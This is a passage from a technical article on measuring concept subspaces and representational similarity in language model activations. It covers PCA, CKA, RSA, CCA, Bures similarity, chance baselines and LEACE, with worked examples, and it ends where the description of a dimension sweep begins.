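# Subspace dimension and representational similarity in language model activations

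## Concepts, subspaces and similarity scores

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, and much of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such models, tries to establish how those numbers encode ideas. A common method is to locate an idea, such as the grammatical number of a verb or the kind of argument a passage makes, in a subspace, which is a small set of directions within the much larger space of numbers the model uses. Representational similarity scores measure how closely the arrangement of items in the subspace matches another arrangement, such as one the researcher expects or one from a different model. The researcher chooses k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. As k increases, the score usually climbs quickly and then flattens, often before k reaches ten. The flattening has more than one possible explanation.

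### Activations and concepts

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that every layer of the model updates. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and its length is the model's hidden size. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and a hidden size of 1,600. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. Much of the evidence on the flattening comes from models within this range. Researchers treat an activation of 4,096 numbers as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they can describe distances and directions between activations. They often keep only the last token's activation, because by that position the model has processed the whole text.

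Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable or, more plainly, a label that can take two or more values. C is the number of values. In the short biographies they study, gender has two values and profession has 28. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give the grammatical number of an English verb three values: singular, plural and not applicable. Yuan and Su (2026) use the word "concept" differently in *Beyond Language*. Their TriForm benchmark covers 18 kinds of reasoning, and they call each kind a concept. Under Naowarat and colleagues' definition, the kind of reasoning is a single concept and C is 18.

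Researchers locate one value of a concept in a model's activations by computing a centroid, the average of the activations of many texts that share the value. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to single texts. For example, Yuan and Su wrote each kind of reasoning in six forms (prose in three languages, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps), with three examples per form. Each of their centroids is therefore the mean of 18 activations, with every form weighted equally.

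Averaging a group of activations into a centroid keeps the group's position but loses its shape. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) therefore treats the activations of a word across contexts as a cloud of points. Hu, Niu and Varma also measured how a change of prompt moves the activations of about 1,000 words. Across their models, the leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in these shifts. Context moves different words in different directions, and an analysis of centroids alone omits that movement.

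### Three centroids in a plane

Suppose a model has a hidden size of two, and the concept is the topic of a text, with the values animal, plant and tool. Let the centroids be (1, 3) for animal, (7, 3) for plant and (7, 9) for tool. Their mean is (5, 5), and subtracting it from each centroid gives (−4, −2), (2, −2) and (2, 4).

A direction is an arrow whose length does not matter. The arrow from the animal centroid to the plant centroid gives one direction, which would be enough for a concept with only two values. The tool centroid lies off that line, so this concept needs two directions. The span of a set of directions is the subspace of all points that can be reached by combining them, and a basis is a minimal set of directions with that span. Many bases span the same plane, so the subspace does not depend on which basis a researcher uses to describe it.

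Some concepts in real models also need more than one direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites work on days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. These models use a two-dimensional structure in their computation, and a single direction is not enough to capture it. Yao, Li and Liu still count the representation as linear, because a plane is a linear object just as a line is.

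Projection replaces a point with the nearest point in a chosen subspace. For example, projecting onto the diagonal line through the mean, along which both coordinates increase at the same rate, moves animal to (2, 2), plant to (5, 5) and tool to (8, 8). Projecting again changes nothing, so the projection P satisfies P² = P.

The diagonal is a special choice here. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For the three centroids the first principal component is the diagonal, with a variance of 12, and the second runs across it, with a variance of 4. The list of variances in descending order, here 12 and 4, is the spectrum. One dimension thus keeps 75% of the variance. What it does to the distances is less even:

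| Pair of centroids | Distance in the plane | Distance on the first component | Distance on the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal and plant | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| plant and tool | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| animal and tool | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The first component preserves the longest distance and shortens the other two. On the second component alone, animal and tool project to the same point.

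A plane is enough for this example because three points always lie in a plane, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In general, C centroids span at most C − 1 dimensions around their mean, so Guerner and colleagues give a concept subspace C − 1 dimensions. For the 18 kinds of reasoning in TriForm, the limit is 17.

Real spectra of this kind can be quite flat. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports the spectrum of six emotion vectors in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text. The six vectors give five components, which hold 34.0, 29.8, 18.8, 11.6 and 5.8% of the variance for emotions taken from AffectNet, a collection of face photographs. The published shares sum to 63.8% for the first two components, 82.6% for three and 94.2% for four. The emotions would therefore count as three-dimensional at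 a threshold of 80% of the variance and five-dimensional at 95%. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses such thresholds, including 95% and 98%, to count dimensions.

The result of PCA also depends on which points go into it. PCA on single activations finds the directions in which texts differ most, for whatever reason. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) applied it to the activations of every token in short prompts and found that 30 components held 40 to 90% of the variance in six models. That range describes the activations as a whole, whereas centroid PCA, which runs the same calculation on centroids, describes only the differences between the values of one concept.

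Yao and colleagues point out that PCA needs a fixed way to measure length, because it ranks directions by variance. If the second coordinate in the example came in units that made its numbers ten times larger, the first principal component would point almost straight along that coordinate, but the three centroids would still span a plane. Such a change of units leaves the full dimension of a subspace the same, but it can change the order of the components and the number needed to reach 80 or 95% of the variance.

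### The plateau

A dimension sweep measures how faithfully keeping only k dimensions preserves the arrangement of a concept's values, and repeats the measurement as k rises from 1. The plateau is the range of k over which adding a dimension hardly changes the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the score that Yuan and Su use rose from 0.265 with one dimension to 0.354 with five, and then only to 0.374 with all 17.

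The explanation is partly arithmetic. PCA sorts its components by variance, so each one adds at most as much variance as the one before. For any data, a curve of cumulative variance against k must therefore flatten or run straight. A similarity score can flatten sooner. The distance between animal and tool is the longest and the other two are equal, both in the plane and on the first component alone. A score that uses only the rank order of the distances would be perfect at k = 1. The second dimension would add nothing to such a score, even though it carries a quarter of the variance and is needed to show that the centroids form a triangle.

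### Origins of the methods

The idea that concepts correspond to directions comes from word embeddings, the fixed word vectors that preceded today's language models. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites Mikolov and colleagues (2013), among others, for the observation that the offset between "men" and "women" roughly equals the one between "king" and "queen". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) gives the general form of the idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. The similarity scores have a separate history. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis, or RSA, for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Because the units of a brain scan do not correspond to those of a computational model, they tabulated the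 dissimilarities between the same stimuli in each and compared the tables. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treated a layer of a neural network as a subspace. They kept the directions that held 99% of the variance and applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the best linear matching between two sets of dimensions. They also found an early plateau in an image classifier, where 25 of a layer's 512 dimensions gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, then proved that CCA, like every other score that ignores invertible linear changes of coordinates, cannot tell representations apart once they have as many independent dimensions as there are examples. A few hundred texts in a space of 4,096 dimensions can easily meet this condition. Their alternative, centered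 kernel alignment (CKA), again compares tables of pairwise similarities and does not have this limitation.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

All of these scores compare one arrangement with another, and their interpretation depends heavily on what the second arrangement is. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield et al., 2014) lists both main uses of RSA: testing a theory by comparing the distances it predicts with measured ones, and comparing the distances measured in two individuals or species.

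In work on language models, researchers write down a target table in advance, which serves the same role as a theory's prediction. Yuan and Su enter 0 for two texts with the same kind of reasoning and 1 for any other pair, then correlate this table with the distances in each of five models. *Context Is King* (2026) similarly compares eight models with a richer target, a ring-shaped order imposed on the concepts. Its similarity scores rose with the models' accuracy at naming neighbours in the ring (a rank correlation of 0.83), which is fair evidence that a match with a well-chosen target can track something the model can use.

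Repeating such a test in several models does not compare the models with one another, because models with different arrangements of topics can get equal scores, and even identical curves. In the example of the three centroids, a second model could have the same triangle with the labels moved round, so that animal and plant are now the distant pair. A table of zeros and ones treats all three topics alike, so both models get the same score against it at every k if the texts scatter around their centroids in the same way. But the distances are 6.0, 6.0 and 8.5 in one model and 8.5, 6.0 and 6.0 in the other, and the correlation between the two sets is −0.5.

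A direct comparison measures one model's distances or subspace against another's. Hu and colleagues compared 23 models this way, using CKA and a measure of the angles between subspaces. Yuan and Su also compared GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B directly and found that their centroid distances correlate at 0.77. In their ten-dimensional subspaces, the two models reach only 0.317 and 0.368 against the target table of zeros and ones. These figures are not on the same scale, because the first uses 18 centroids and the other two use 324 single texts. Results also depend on the choice of score. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* applies CKA, RSA and plain cosine similarity to the same six vectors and warns that agreement can be high on one score without being high on the others.

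### Three readings of the plateau

The most direct interpretation is that a concept occupies only a few dimensions, so further dimensions add little. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) found that a single direction separated literal from figurative uses of nouns well in the later layers of several models, and that the separation got worse as the subspace grew.

Another reading is that the concept extends well past the plateau, and the later dimensions carry information about it that barely affects the score. Naowarat and colleagues found that in HuBERT, a speech model, larger subspaces captured speaker identity better, up to 700 dimensions, the largest size they tried.

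The plateau could also come from the measure and the procedure, in which case its position indicates little about the concept. Kornblith and colleagues note that distances between examples depend mainly on the large principal components, and *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the top three components largely determine the CKA between neighbouring layers of a language model.

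## How each similarity score responds to an added dimension

If the similarity score produces the plateau, a plateau should also appear when there is no concept to find. A simple check is to keep only the first k principal components of a representation and score this truncated copy against the original. The copy differs from the original only in the components it leaves out, so the curve of score against k depends only on the choice of score and the representation's spectrum. Four common scores give very different curves.

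### Four scores and the changes that do not affect them

Let X be a table with one row per text (or centroid) and one column per dimension, with each column's mean subtracted. Y is a second table for the same texts, possibly with a different number of columns.

RSA compares distances. It correlates the distance between texts i and j in X with the distance between the same two texts in Y, over all pairs:

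RSA(X, Y) = corr(dᵢⱼ(X), dᵢⱼ(Y)).

Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the points together does not change the score, because every Euclidean distance stays the same. Uniform scaling has no effect either. If the correlation uses ranks, any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order also has no effect.

Linear CKA compares inner products. The table XXᵀ, known as the Gram matrix, holds the inner product of every pair of rows, and

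CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling do not affect it, but stretching a single dimension does.

RSA becomes equivalent to CKA when the row and column means are subtracted from its table of distances, according to a 2024 proof by Alex Williams that Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) cite in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) confirmed this numerically in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They also found that the more common versions of RSA, which omit this centring step, are mostly independent of CKA, so a high value of one did not guarantee a high value of the other. A result about CKA therefore carries over to an RSA study only if the study used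 the centred version.

CCA looks for a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the texts' positions correlate as strongly as possible. It records that correlation, ρ₁, then looks for the next pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual summary is the mean,

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k,

where k is the smaller of the two numbers of dimensions. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses this mean, while Kang and colleagues average the squares of the correlations. CCA rescales every direction before comparing, so, as *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) notes, the mean does not change under any invertible linear map. Stretching one dimension a thousandfold has no effect. The cut-off in SVCCA varies a great deal between studies: where Raghu and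 colleagues kept 99% of the variance, Kang and colleagues kept ten components.

The normalised Bures similarity has almost the same form as CKA:

NBS(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / √(‖XXᵀ‖∗ · ‖YYᵀ‖∗).

The asterisk marks the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. CKA uses the squares of the singular values instead, which causes most of the differences below. The Bures similarity is also the best match achievable by rotating one set of points onto the other, which makes it the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, another common score. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) uses the same quantity to compare embeddings of scientific articles. It notes that the matching removes differences in rotation, reflection and overall scale but no other deformation, and that adding columns of zeros to the narrower table handles unequal widths. *A Better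 Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) instead projects both systems to a common number of dimensions, which for 18 centroids could be at most 17.

None of the four scores depends on the basis used for the activations, but some other statistics do. One is the stability score in *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), which randomly splits the coordinates of one representation into two halves, computes the distances between texts from each half, and averages the correlation between the two sets of distances over many splits. Rotating one representation into its principal components reduced this score from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA with the original stayed at 1.000. The rotation preserved all the information but concentrated the variance in a few coordinates, so the two halves no longer held similar mixtures. In language encoders, keeping 300 principal components gave a CKA of 0.993 with the full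 representation but lowered stability from 0.761 to −0.098. Since the rotation alone can have this effect, the drop is not evidence that the discarded dimensions mattered.

### A representation against its own first components

Kang and colleagues write CCA and CKA in a form that makes the truncation easy to follow. Each principal component i of X has a variance λᵢ and a pattern uᵢ, which lists the positions of the texts along that component, scaled to length 1. The components of Y likewise have variances μₐ and patterns wₐ. Let Mᵢₐ be the squared inner product of uᵢ and wₐ, which is 1 if the two patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Then

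CKA = Σᵢ Σₐ λᵢ μₐ Mᵢₐ / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σₐ μₐ²),

and CCA, in the version with squared correlations, is the plain sum of all the Mᵢₐ divided by k. CKA weights each overlap by the two variances, and CCA gives every overlap the same weight.

Now let Y be X cut down to its first k components. The patterns and variances of Y are those of X up to k, so Mᵢₐ is 1 where i and a are the same component and 0 everywhere else. The scores follow directly:

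- The numerator of CKA is the sum of λᵢ² up to k. Dividing by the two square roots gives CKA = √(sum of λᵢ² up to k / sum of all λᵢ²).
- The singular values of XᵀY are λ₁ to λₖ, so the Bures similarity is √(sum of λᵢ up to k / sum of all λᵢ), the square root of the share of variance kept.
- The k overlaps in CCA are all 1, so the mean over the kept dimensions is 1 at every k.

RSA has no equally general formula, but the case of normally distributed activations and squared distances is simple. Each component then adds an independent term to every distance, with variance proportional to λᵢ². As the number of texts grows, the correlation approaches the same square root as CKA.

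For the three centroids from the previous section, whose two components have variances of 12 and 4, keeping one component gives a CKA of √(144/160) = 0.95 and a Bures similarity of √(12/16) = 0.87. CCA is 1 and, as noted there, so is a rank-based RSA.

The scores separate much further when the spectrum has a long tail. Suppose a representation has 1,000 dimensions and the variance of component i is 1/i. The variances then sum to 7.49 and their squares to 1.64. The table shows the calculated scores:

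| k | Variance kept | CKA | Bures similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.97 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 100 | 69% | 0.997 | 0.83 | 1 |

CKA passes 0.95 at k = 6, whereas the Bures similarity reaches that value only at k = 482. Nothing in the data changes at k = 5, and the first five dimensions capture less than a third of the variance, even though CKA alone would suggest a representation with about five dimensions. CCA is flat from the start because its denominator grows with k. Dividing the same overlaps by the full 1,000 dimensions would make the score rise linearly from 0.01 at k = 10 to 1 at k = 1,000.

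The gap between CKA and the Bures similarity depends on how uneven the spectrum is. If all D variances are equal, both scores equal √(k/D). The spectrum of the six emotion vectors in Qwen3-VL lies between the two extremes. The published variance shares imply a CKA of 0.67, 0.89, 0.97 and 0.99 for one to four components, and Bures similarities of 0.58, 0.80, 0.91 and 0.97. Here the choice of score would shift the apparent plateau by about one dimension.

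### Tests on neural recordings

Cloos and colleagues proved a closely related result for replacing a single principal component with random noise of the same variance. If there are enough samples for the noise to be nearly unrelated to the other components, CKA with the original data falls by the component's share of the summed squared variances, and the Bures similarity falls by its share of the summed variances. The loss is therefore quadratic in the component's variance for CKA and linear for the Bures similarity. Unlike the truncation formulas, these have no square root, because the noise keeps the component's variance in the denominator. In the 1/i example, replacing the first component would leave a CKA of 0.39 and a Bures similarity of 0.87. Replacing the tenth would leave 0.994 and 0.987, so the Bures similarity falls more than CKA for this smaller component.

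They then made the replacement in five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, and the measured scores followed the predicted quadratic and linear curves. The angular Procrustes score behaves like the Bures similarity when the damaged component is large, but changes more than the Bures similarity when the component is small, because the arccosine is steep near a perfect match.

In another experiment, the same group started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its score against a reference dataset, recording how well the adjusted data captured each component of the reference. The data always captured the largest component first. When the reference had two components of unequal variance, the data captured the smaller one much later, and at a far higher score, when optimised for CKA than for angular Procrustes. This difference disappeared when the variances were equal.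 Random data with the same variance spectrum as the recordings closely reproduced the results, which is good evidence that the spectrum drives the effect. The group cautions that the experiment cannot fully separate the behaviour of the score from that of the optimiser.

The components that CKA neglects can matter. In recordings from the frontal eye field, a brain area involved in eye movements, a decoder identified the monkey's task less accurately from data optimised to a CKA near 1 than from the recordings themselves. A flat CKA curve in a dimension sweep is therefore weak evidence that the remaining dimensions carry no information. No single threshold marked a good score across datasets. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough in one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

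### A few dominant dimensions

In transformer language models, a few activation coordinates often have far larger values than the rest. Their effect on a similarity score depends on whether their values vary between texts. Centring, which subtracts each column's mean, removes a coordinate that is large but constant. Without centring, such a coordinate affects cosine distances because it makes all activations point in nearly the same direction.

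A coordinate that is both large and variable can produce a plateau by itself. Suppose 999 dimensions each have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 100, which is 9% of the total. Comparing that one dimension with the full set gives a CKA of √(10,000/10,999) = 0.95 and a Bures similarity of 0.30. A sweep scored with CKA would be nearly flat from k = 1, even though 91% of the variance is left out at that point. The finding that three components largely determine the CKA between neighbouring layers of a language model fits this pattern.

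Deleting the dominant component has the opposite effect. When Raju deleted it from synthetic data whose variances fall as 1/i², CKA with the original data dropped from 1.0 to 0.27. The truncation formula, applied to everything except the first component, gives 0.28. Raju also found that the leading component in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, held 4.5% of the variance on a set of everyday photographs and 20.6% on satellite images. The size of the effect in the same model can therefore change with the texts or images a researcher chooses.

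Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before the analysis would remove some of this dominance, but it would also change the CKA and Bures curves. CCA on the full representation would stay the same because the division is an invertible linear map. SVCCA scores could change, since the division can affect which components SVCCA keeps.

### When one high score implies another

If CKA is 1, the two tables of squared distances are identical up to scale, so RSA is also 1 and every text has the same nearest neighbours in both representations. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order a family of such comparisons by strength and prove that the weaker ones do not imply the stronger ones. Two representations can have all their distances in the same order, which makes rank-based RSA perfect, while CKA is close to zero. This can happen when the texts vary along few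 directions relative to the number of texts and one set of distances is a strongly nonlinear function of the other.

Real scores are never perfect, and the relations between scores are weaker below 1. Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once to map which combinations are possible. On the frontal eye field data, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Similarly, in the 1/i example at k = 10, CKA is 0.97 while Bures similarity is 0.63.

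*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves a weak guarantee in the other direction. If two Gram matrices differ by at most ε (in the norm ‖·‖ above), some rotation brings the two sets of points within (2D)^¼ · √ε of each other, where D is the number of dimensions. Truncating the 1/i example at k = 10 changes its Gram matrix by 0.31, so the bound on the distance is 3.7, which is larger than the norm of the whole representation (2.7). The actual distance is 2.1. The bound is informative only when the inner products agree much more closely than this.

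In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of score may matter less than such examples suggest. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without any unneeded units, and a linear map relates the networks at two adjacent layers, then their individual units at the earlier layer must also match one to one, up to scale, so a loose form of agreement implies a strict one. The result relies on the nonlinear step between the layers and on every unit being needed for the task. A truncated copy of an activation meets neither condition, so the theorem does not apply to a sweep, where CKA and the Bures similarity still differ.

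### Sampling and chance levels

All the curves so far assume that the components are known exactly. Kang and colleagues studied the effect of recording only some of a brain's neurons. The leading components are preserved, but the estimated smaller ones mix with one another, and CCA and CKA come out too low. In a constructed example with 200 stimuli and 30 neurons, one model matched the brain's first three components, and a second model matched the next three more closely. The second model had the higher true SVCCA, but the first scored higher when only some neurons were sampled. Researchers can read every unit of an open language model, so they can avoid this source of error.

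For language models, the more relevant problem is that added dimensions can inflate scores. With few texts and many dimensions, unrelated representations overlap by chance, so their CKA score is above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this chance level grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to samples. CCA, SVCCA, RSA and Procrustes scores were also inflated in simulations with unrelated random data.

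Shi and colleagues give the exact value for CKA when the texts of one model are paired at random with those of the other. It depends on the participation ratio, PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², a measure of how many dimensions share the variance. PR is 1 if a single component holds everything and D if all D variances are equal. With m texts,

chance CKA = √(PR of X · PR of Y) / (m − 1).

Small sets of centroids can have a high CKA even when they are unrelated. The six emotion vectors have a PR of 3.9, so two sets with that spectrum and no real correspondence would have an average CKA of 3.9/5 = 0.78. A score of 0.8 between two such sets would therefore be very weak evidence that they correspond.

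The chance level also rises as the subspace dimension k grows, because each added dimension raises the participation ratio. For two models with 18 centroids each and variances of 1/i, the calculated chance CKA is 0.06 at k = 1, 0.15 at k = 3, 0.21 at k = 5 and 0.33 at k = 10. The chance level of CCA rises faster. Under random pairing of m centroids, its mean squared correlation is k/(m − 1), which here is 0.59 at k = 10 and 1 at k = 17. Shared labels also raise this baseline, for a separate reason. With 324 single texts instead of 18 centroids, the same spectrum gives a chance CKA of 0.02 at k = 10. When two models are compared on centroids, part of the early rise in similarity can therefore be due to chance.

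A standard correction for CKA removes the terms that compare each text with itself. Shi and colleagues prove that the corrected score averages zero under random pairing. With m centroids, individual scores typically deviate from zero by √(2/(m(m − 3))), which is 0.09 for 18 centroids and 0.33 for six. The corrected score is still biased when there is real similarity. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a related distance that does.

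Gröger and colleagues use a correction that works for any score. They shuffle one model's texts many times, set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale so that a perfect match stays at 1. They warn that grouped texts need shuffles that preserve the grouping. This applies to benchmarks like TriForm, which has several versions of each kind of reasoning. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, raw CKA rose with the language model's ability (a correlation of 0.86). The correction lowered this correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

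Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. The corrected score was the maximum over all pairs of layers, and the layers with the highest participation ratio set the chance level for that maximum, even if the best match is between other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the score this way changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its sign after correction. A researcher who picks the best layer separately at each k in a sweep would have the same problem.

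## How a concept subspace is found and its dimension swept

The truncated copies in the previous section kept the leading components of an entire representation. To sweep the dimension of a concept subspace, the researcher first has to find directions that carry the concept. Several methods do this, and they can return different subspaces from the same activations.

### Estimators

For a concept with two values, the simplest estimator is the difference in means, which subtracts the mean activation for one value from the mean activation for the other. A common alternative takes matched pairs of texts that differ in the concept, subtracts the activations within each pair, and uses the first principal component of the differences. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes both and cites earlier work in which the difference in means often recovered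 the better direction. One possible reason is that PCA first subtracts the average difference, which is the quantity of interest. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, this step would reduce all the differences to zero.

With more than two values, a researcher can take the difference between every pair of centroids, stack the differences in a table and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. The three centroids for animal, plant and tool have the differences (6, 0), (0, 6) and (6, 6). SVD returns the diagonal and the direction across it, with squared singular values of 108 and 36. Centroid PCA gave the same two directions with variances of 12 and 4, which is the same ratio. The two estimators always agree in this way if every centroid has equal weight, because

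Σ (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ = C · Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ,

where the left side sums over pairs of centroids, the right side over single centroids, and μ̄ is their mean.

The equivalence fails if the table holds something else. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) stacks one difference per matched pair of texts. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* combines the differences between concrete and abstract sentences from a model's layers, so its subspace can have several dimensions even though it compares only two groups. Weighting the centroids also matters. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies how three language models represent the digits, carries and other quantities in arithmetic problems. It multiplies each centroid's deviation from the mean by the square root of its share of the problems, so that rare values have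 less influence.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for how widely the texts scatter around their centroids, by finding directions with a high ratio of variance between centroids to variance within groups. Suppose the texts about animals, plants and tools have a within-group variance of 16 along the diagonal and 1 across it. The ratio is 12/16 = 0.75 along the diagonal and 4/1 = 4 across it, so LDA ranks the two directions in the opposite order to centroid PCA. LDA requires inverting the within-group covariance, which is impossible with fewer texts than dimensions and unreliable with only slightly more. Kumar and colleagues had between 0.7 and 2.4 problems per dimension, and did not interpret the ratios from their full-space LDA because sampling noise inflates them.

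A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the concept's value from an activation x. In its usual form, the probability of value c is proportional to exp(w_c · x + b_c), and the weight vectors w_c span the subspace. Adding the same vector to every w_c does not change the probabilities, so they depend on the weight vectors only through their differences.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) aims to remove a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It first whitens the activations, transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions correlate. It then computes the covariance between the whitened activations and the labels, removes the directions this covariance spans, and reverses the whitening. On the data used for fitting, no linear classifier can then do better than always guessing the most common label. The removed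 part defines the concept subspace.

Other methods learn a subspace by intervention. The researcher fixes k, starts with k trial directions, swaps the part of the activation that lies along them between two inputs, and adjusts the directions until the model's output changes as it should if only the concept's value had changed. These methods use the model's behaviour as well as its activations. Naowarat and colleagues exclude them from their comparison because it is unclear how to apply them to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, or to speech models.

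### Why C centroids span at most C − 1 dimensions

The deviations of the centroids from the overall mean, weighted by group size, always sum to zero. Any C − 1 of them therefore determine the last one, which cannot add a new direction. In the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, this forces the last singular value to zero. The same limit applies to LDA and LEACE, which use the same deviations, and to the differences between a probe's weight vectors. If a researcher does not subtract the overall mean, C centroids can span C dimensions, but the extra direction reflects the position of the whole dataset.

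A concept with two values therefore yields exactly one direction if its centroids differ, so finding that gender is one-dimensional under these estimators is not evidence about the model. Guerner and colleagues also obtained a single direction for the grammatical number of verbs, because they dropped the value "not applicable" when they fitted LEACE. They then measured the information about number in GPT-2 Large's word predictions. Erasing the direction removed 78% of this information, but the direction alone carried only 52%. They suggest that correlated features or a nonlinear encoding could explain the shortfall.

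The limit applies to centroids, but a concept can also affect how activations scatter. *MANCE* (2026) first applies LEACE to concepts with two values, which makes the two centroids equal. A nonlinear classifier can still recover the concept from directions in which one group varies more than the other, so *MANCE* removes two more directions in each of the 119 settings it covers.

Some estimators avoid the limit by using more than one vector per value. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two ways to find a subspace for the language in which a mathematics problem is written, using eleven languages. The first uses the eleven language means, so its subspace has at most ten dimensions. The second subtracts the mean vector of a problem's translations from the vector of each translation, then analyses the differences for all problems together. The number of problems therefore also affects how many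 dimensions it can find.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues evaluate a subspace with four measures. They train linear classifiers inside the subspace and in its complement, which is what remains after removing it:

- Retention is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy for the concept in the complement.
- Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace.
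- Interference is the error rate for the second concept in the complement.

A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. The measures were tested on gender and profession in the biographies mentioned earlier, using one BERT activation per biography. The table gives the results in percent. The rows marked "best" give the ideal value for each measure, which is the accuracy or error obtained either from the full activation or by always guessing the most common value.

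| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, probe | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, best | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, probe | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, best | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Both methods retain each concept fully, and classifiers do slightly better in the subspaces than in the full space. For profession, Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to classifiers generalising better in fewer dimensions. The methods differ sharply in leakage. After the probe's gender subspace is removed, a new classifier still identifies gender with 98.7% accuracy. BERT therefore represents gender redundantly, and a subspace with high retention is not necessarily the only one that encodes the concept. Removing LEACE's profession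 subspace leaves no detectable profession information, but it raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

A small example shows how a probe's direction can leave much of the information about a concept outside it. Suppose singular and plural verbs have centroids (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Within each group, the activations follow a normal distribution with a variance of 2 in the first coordinate, a variance of 1 in the second, and a covariance of 1. The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting it from the first makes the groups easier to tell apart. The first coordinate alone classifies 92% of verbs correctly, while the first minus the second classifies 98% correctly, so a probe learns the direction of that difference. Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two coordinates, which is still 81% accurate. Removing the first coordinate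 instead leaves only the second, which is no better than chance.

LEACE combines the advantages of both by reading the concept along LDA's direction, which in this example is also the probe's, and subtracting it along the line between the centroids. This gives 98% inside the subspace and 50% outside it. The BERT figures fit this explanation. For profession, LDA has the same retention and purity as LEACE (76.0 and 26.6), while centroid PCA has almost the same leakage and interference (29.8 and 14.8). The choice between a centroid method and a probing method therefore affects what remains outside the subspace more than what is inside it.

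LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit it. On unseen biographies, gender leakage was 58.6% against an ideal of 53.5%, and it rose to 68.5% in a BERT model fine-tuned to classify professions.

### The sweep as an algorithm

A careful sweep has the following steps:

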